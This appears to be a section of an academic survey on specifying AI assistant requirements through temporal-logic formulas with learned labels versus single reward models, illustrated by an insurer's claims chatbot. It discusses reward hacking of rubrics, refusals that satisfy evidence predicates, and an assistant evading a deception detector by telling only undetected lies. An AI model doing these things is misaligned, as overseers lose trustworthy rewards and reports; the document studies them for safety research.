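Language models learn to exploit rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls it "linguistic reward hacking" when a response satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its meaning. If the insurer's rubric includes "explains how to appeal", the assistant could add the same useless paragraph about appeals to every reply. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which models learned to satisfy the literal wording of rubrics while the overall quality of their answers fell.

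The grader can also be biased. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + B + ε.

B is the effect of biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average of B. Splitting the reward into criteria reduces only the noise. If a grader's errors on 16 equally weighted criteria are independent, the average score has a quarter of the noise of a single score. But if the grader marks long answers too generously on all 16, the average has the same bias.

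One countermeasure, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly removes some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* instead repairs weak criteria before training. A single learned reward model has a similar problem. *RubricArmor* cites a study in which true quality eventually fell as training kept increasing the learned reward.

### The case for a single model

Some qualities are easier to recognize than to define. A manager may know which of two letters to a bereaved customer is better without being able to say why. A single reward model can learn from such choices, but someone has to name the qualities that matter before anyone can train separate predicates for them.

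Elkoussy and Perez wanted to know whether an agent's answers about software were based on files it had opened, which was hard to capture in a predicate. Their predicate required every name and number in the answer to appear in the output of some tool. A language-model judge assessed whether the log supported every claim. The two gave the same verdict on 77.6% of the logs, but the predicate accepted 20.9% of all answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two unrelated tests with those acceptance rates would agree about 75% of the time, so the predicate hardly measures the same thing as the judge, though the judge isn't necessarily right.

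The predicate also accepts any refusal that contains no names or numbers. When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to answer only from evidence, most of the improvement in the two larger models came from refusals. G ¬deceived has the same weakness, since an assistant can satisfy it by never answering a question. A reward model that scores the whole conversation can penalize unhelpfulness without a separate rule.

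Predicates can also interact. Suppose an apology improves a refusal but is out of place in a reply that grants the request. A linear score has a single weight for "apology", which would have to be positive for refusals and negative for replies that grant the request. Mu and colleagues avoid this by using different rules for refusals and for requests that the chatbot should fulfill. LTL can express such conditions too, but someone has to think of them, and 20 propositions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A monolithic model may learn the important combinations from rankings.

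The insurer may also lack a proposition it needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a temporal-logic monitor to recorded runs from three existing collections. The records rarely included approvals and never included the time of an action, so rules that depended on them could do little more than flag risky types of action. A monolithic model may recognize a customer's informal approval of a payment in a chat even though no detector looks for it, but no model can recover an approval that the log doesn't mention. A monolithic model that reads only transcripts must also give the mistaken assistant and the deceiving one the same score.

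The insurer could combine the designs by using one learned reward model for general quality and formulas for its firm requirements. If it adds the two scores, as Mu and colleagues do, a very helpful reply can make up for a violation. Setting the reward to zero after any violation prevents this, but then a good conversation gets no reward if the "deceived" predicate is wrongly marked true even once.

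### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the two designs by training a language assistant with each. Alamdari and colleagues compared auditors, and used prompted general-purpose language models as judges, not reward models fitted to rankings of conversations. Elkoussy and Perez trained a language model on temporal rules, but without learned labels or a single reward model for comparison. Mu and colleagues applied learned predicates to single responses. Li and colleagues compared both designs during training, but only in a grid world and with a simulated robot.

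A direct test would start with one set of customer conversations and two copies of the same assistant. One copy would train on rewards computed from learned labels and a temporal formula, and the other on rewards from a monolithic reward model. Reviewers who knew neither the formula nor the reward model would then judge new conversations and look for faults nobody had anticipated. A third copy trained with perfect labels would show how much of any difference came from labeling errors, for requirements where such labels exist. The two learned rewards should also take the same total effort to build, since labeling 150 propositions takes far longer than ranking one conversation.

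## Does enrichment only move the specification problem?

An insurer may need months of work and thousands of reviewed conversations before it can label "deceived". One may wonder what it has gained by writing its requirement as G ¬deceived. A critic could argue that it has gained nothing:

1. A proof that a system satisfies a formula is a proof about label traces, not about what happens to customers.
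2. With predicates such as "harmed" and "deceived", the disputed content lies in the label. Nobody argues about the formula.
3. No independent specification exists against which anyone could verify the labeler.

If the label is simply "requirement met", enrichment moves the whole specification problem into the labeler, which is unverified. For more specific labels, whether this happens depends on the labeler.

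### Proofs about label traces

For example, the soundness theorem by Alamdari and colleagues assumes a perfect labeler. Without that assumption, the monitor's verdicts are still correct for the label trace, but not necessarily for the conversation. If the labeler never outputs "deceived", the monitor never reports a violation of G ¬deceived, even if the assistant deceives customers.

The critic is right about this, but the same is true of all formal verification. Even a proof that no case closes with an unanswered complaint depends on the entries in the case file. The important question is how much confidence carries over from the formal model to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple calculation for proofs that rely on a model of the environment. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets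 a requirement in the model meets it in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and n = 50, this is 60.5%. The calculation assumes that the probability of error at each step is at most ε whatever happened in earlier steps. Without that assumption, only the union bound holds, and it guarantees 50%.

### Where people disagree

Some disagreements are about the formula. The insurer's lawyers may argue over whether a later correction makes up for a deception, which is the difference between G ¬deceived and G(deceived → F corrected). They may also argue over how soon the assistant must report a harm. Whether the label contains the rest of the dispute depends on where the label comes from:

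| Source of the label | Example | What the insurer has to trust | Is the disputed content in the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History variable | "deadline missed" | the update rule and the basic labels it reads | no |
| Combined runs | "leaked" | that the copies differ only in the private file, and that the tested pairs are enough | no, apart from what counts as private |
| Simulated alternative | "harmed" | the environment model, its assumptions about chance, the baseline, the utilities | mostly |
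| Formal definition | "deceived" | the definition, the causal model, the agent's utilities or its replies in tests | mostly, but in writing |
| Learned detector | "deceived" | the training examples, the test sample, and stable error rates after training | yes |

The counter for the reporting deadline has five short rules that anyone can check. If people disagree about "harm", their disagreement is about the label the counter reads, and the counter adds nothing to it. Comparing the replies in two runs is just as uncontroversial. The insurer does have to decide whether an assistant may choose its wording by tossing a coin, but it does so in the formula, by choosing between two versions of noninterference.

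The label matters much more when it relies on simulated alternatives. The customer who accepted €800 lost either €200 or nothing, depending on the baseline. A formal definition of deception involves similar choices, but a critic can point to the faulty condition. For example, the definition that counted honest persuasion as deception needed one more condition about where the customer's false belief came from. A learned detector has no such condition to correct, so if honest misreadings are labelled as lies in its training examples, somebody has to notice the error from its output.

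### Ways to check a labeler

A formal definition can serve as the specification for a labeler that needs less computation. In the war game, where a program can check every condition for deception, an engineer could compare a detector's output with the exact label in every setting. The comparison wouldn't show that the definition is right, but people can test a definition on cases they agree on.

Rival definitions of harm also help, because they agree on some cases. Richens and colleagues disagree with Beckers and colleagues about the officer who doesn't rescue the drowning soldier. But if the assistant refuses a valid €500 claim that the staff would have paid, both definitions imply that it harmed the customer, given any sensible baseline or default utility. A labeler that outputs "not harmed" in that case is wrong by either definition.

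Human auditors provide another standard, though an imperfect one. Suppose the auditors mislabel 5% of conversations and the detector also mislabels 5%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of conversations, so the detector looks worse than it is. If they make the same errors, they never disagree, and the detector appears perfect. Shared errors are more worrying because detectors usually learn from human labels. Auditors also need more than transcripts to identify deception that depends on intent.

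Measured error rates show how often a labeler disagrees with the auditors' standard on the conversations the auditors sampled. They don't determine what the label should mean, and they may no longer apply once the insurer retrains the assistant.

None of this is a specification that decides every case. If the critic demands one, they are probably right that no independent specification exists for "harmed" or "deceived". But an insurer can find out that a labeler is bad without a complete specification.

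### Smaller questions, reusable parts and traceable faults

Defenders of enrichment can reply that it replaces a large question with several small ones. "Is this message a complaint?" is easier to answer than "Did the assistant follow the complaints policy?" Small language models that only labeled events also did at least as well as much larger ones that judged whole logs.

However, "did the assistant deceive this customer?" is no smaller a question than requirement (c). To make it smaller, the insurer has to split the label too, for example into what the reply claims, what the clause covers, how the assistant interprets the clause, what the customer believes, and whether her decision matters to the assistant. These questions are easier to check one at a time, but each additional label can introduce errors.

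Labels are also reusable. The insurer can use one labeler for "harm" to require that the assistant avoid harm, report it and offer compensation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar benefit for whole specifications. Once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking a new AI system against them should take much less work than the first check, whereas developers have to repeat a full set of empirical tests for every system.

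Reusing a label also repeats its faults in every rule that uses it. If the labeler doesn't count hidden fees as harm, none of the three rules covers them. A label that suits one product may also be wrong for another. For example, a two-week delay is a nuisance in a claim for a stolen bicycle but can be serious in a claim for surgery.

A third advantage is that faults are easier to trace. The monitor by Alamdari and colleagues keeps a record, so a manager who disputes a violation can see whether the labeler mistook a question for a complaint or the formula requires something nobody intended.

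But the monitor adds an entry only when the formula changes. When the labeler misses a deception, G ¬deceived doesn't change, so the monitor records nothing. The record therefore helps the insurer investigate false alarms, but not missed deceptions. If the label came from a learned detector, the record of a false alarm shows which message triggered it but not why.

The formal part can also make the informal part look more reliable than it is. Alamdari and colleagues warn of the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal representation fails to capture the complexity of a social concept. They also warn that companies may deploy unsafe systems because they trust their monitors too much, and they add that what goes into a formula reflects a choice about whose interests to prioritize. Labels reflect such a choice too. An insurer that outputs "harmed" only for losses above €100, for example, ignores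 smaller losses that matter a great deal to its poorest customers.

Sometimes a label that is easier to check is enough. Alamdari and colleagues cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held liable for false statements by its chatbot. An insurer that mainly fears such liability could label "false statement about cover" instead of "deceived". Auditors can check that label against the wording of the policy, without any theory of what the assistant believed. The label would miss replies that are true but misleading, so it can't fully replace (c).

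### Young's impossibility theorem

A stronger claim comes from Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*: no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The theorem is

I(O; I) < H(O).

H(O) is the entropy of O, a measure in bits of how uncertain the classification is. I(O; I) is the mutual information, the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. The proof runs as follows:

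1. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. A perfect specification would have I(O; I) = H(O), which means that it would determine O completely.
3. These two statements contradict each other, so no specification is perfect.

The statement about perfect specifications is correct, because the mutual information is H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification. The argument is weak where it infers that something external must contain information that the specification lacks. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of ten forbidden fees, and a charge counts as harmful if and only if it is on the list. The list is external to the insurer's specification, but the insurer can copy it into the specification, and then no uncertainty remains.

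Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about its territory. But a map can still show correctly which country every town is in, and a harm label needs only one such fact about each situation. We could define "external" to mean that the specification can't determine O. The theorem would then be true by definition, but someone would still have to show that harm is external in this sense. As stated, the theorem also fails for a system that can't reach any harmful situation, since H(O) and I(O; I) are then both zero.

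The counting argument that rules out programs for most sets of traces supports a sounder conclusion, that most classifications of an infinite set of situations have no finite specification. It doesn't show that the classification of situations by harm is one of those without a finite specification.

Based on the theorem, Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better aligned systems. A labeler that outputs "harmful" for every harmless reply and "harmless" for every harmful one achieves the highest possible ratio, 1, because its output determines O completely.

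The suggested way of measuring the ratio is also doubtful. Young would estimate H(O) from human disagreement, but the two can differ. If people agreed about every scenario they labeled and half of the scenarios were harmful, disagreement would be zero while the entropy of the labels was 1 bit. In a hypothetical example, people label 1,000 medical triage scenarios, H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system achieves a mutual information of 0.4 bits. The gap of 0.4 bits would only show that this system is imperfect, not that every system must be.

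In a separate part of the paper, on ambiguity, Young defines the semantic entropy of a concept as the entropy of the distribution of its possible meanings. If people use "harm" equally often for physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage, its semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the ground truth when semantic entropy is above zero. To support this, Young infers I(O; I) < H(O) from H(O) > 0, but the copied list of fees is a counterexample if some charges are on it and others aren't.

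The ambiguity also casts doubt on the assumption that there is one true classification O. An insurer could use three labels, "injured", "distressed" and "lost money". People would then disagree about which of these the formula should forbid. Enrichment can therefore also move a dispute from a label into the formula, which everyone can read.

The informal examples in the paper are more persuasive than the theorem. Without an independent definition of harm, the makers of a specification can dismiss every counterexample as not truly harmful. If a robot follows all its rules but causes psychological harm, they can say psychological harm was never on their list of harms. An insurer that writes its own standard for "harmed" can do the same. This risk is a good reason to let outsiders choose the test cases.

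Young also considers the objection that doctors manage without a complete definition of harm, and replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in all domains. But an assistant that only settles insurance claims doesn't act in all domains, and an incomplete specification may cover nearly every case the assistant encounters. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the paper's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

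### Specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI

The research program that Dalrymple and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI depends heavily on good specifications. It combines three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or limits the probability that it doesn't. They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The insurer's equivalents might be:

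| Level | Specification | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no rules |
| 1 | the intuitions of human judges | staff rate conversations |
| 2 | natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | a language model reads the complaints policy and judges the logs |
| 3 | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | requirement (a) over entries in the case file |
| 4 | logic at the top level, with neural networks for some human concepts | G ¬deceived with a learned detector |
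| 5 | parts that AI systems write and humans audit | an AI system drafts a definition of "deceived" and auditors check each condition |
| 6 | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | a full formal definition of harm to customers |
| 7 | everything humans might want, in all contexts | none |

Enrichment with learned labels is level 4. The ranking assumes that each approach succeeds, so an insurer can still reasonably trust its level 3 rule about complaints more than its level 4 rule about deception.

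Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that harm is easy to specify. A rule against harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Learning a reward function from human data has its own difficulty, because most kinds of data fit several reward functions, even in unlimited quantities. They discuss several ways to make the task easier:

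- **Conservative rules** are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The insurer could require a clerk to approve every refusal, and would then not need a label for wrongful refusals.
- **System-level rules** apply to the result instead of the components. Engineers can't formally define what it means to recognize every object on a road correctly, but they can require that the car doesn't collide with anything. Similarly, an insurer could check its accounts to see whether each customer received what the payment table prescribes, without a specification for every detector involved.
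- **Comparing candidates** means asking AI systems for cases in which two proposed specifications differ, so that people can decide between them. The drowning soldier is such a case for harm.

Customers' reactions are hard to predict, and the same paper suggests listing a set of possible human behaviors and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids relying on a learned model of the customer. But if the set includes a customer who misreads every letter, hardly any reply will meet the specification.

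Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal objective, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. This is fair, but it doesn't make any label more accurate. Another argument is that regulators and the public can examine an explicit specification and challenge its assumptions. At level 4, however, they can read the formula but not the neural network that supplies "deceived".

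### Objections to the program

Critics of the program object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical and social world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs didn't cover the landing itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

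Misinformation is the critics' best example of something that is hard to specify. An authentic photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, and a chatbot's developer doesn't know where a reply will end up. A formal rule against misinforming people would have to specify which later uses count and who might be misled.

Ordinary software has the same problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every server the program might contact.

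Defenders answer that the critics are attacking a more ambitious proposal than the actual one. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority, whereas predicting from the sequence alone whether it would harm people might require simulating a human body for years. The early projects that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest are similarly narrow, such as synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

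A machine can check the label "has a valid signature" exactly. The authority that signs must now judge harm, but this can be an improvement, because the authority can spend weeks on a difficult sequence, consult experts and be held accountable for its mistakes. An insurer makes a similar change when it replaces "fair refusal" with "refusal approved by a senior clerk".

Some defenders also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. In first-order logic, the theorem guarantees that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But it applies only after somebody has written down the axioms and defined "safe". Better automated theorem provers don't remove that task, although AI systems may help to draft the definitions.

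Defenders also note that engineers have written down design rules that produce safe bridges, and that a proof assistant could check whether a design follows them. Critics reply that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably make it do so while following every rule. In the same way, a definition of "deceived" that works for ordinary replies may fail for an assistant whose training rewarded it for avoiding the label.

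Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at optimizing or planning. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system has no reason to optimize further. G ¬deceived can be satisfied completely, but if a detector assigns the label, an assistant can also do this by telling only lies that the detector misses.
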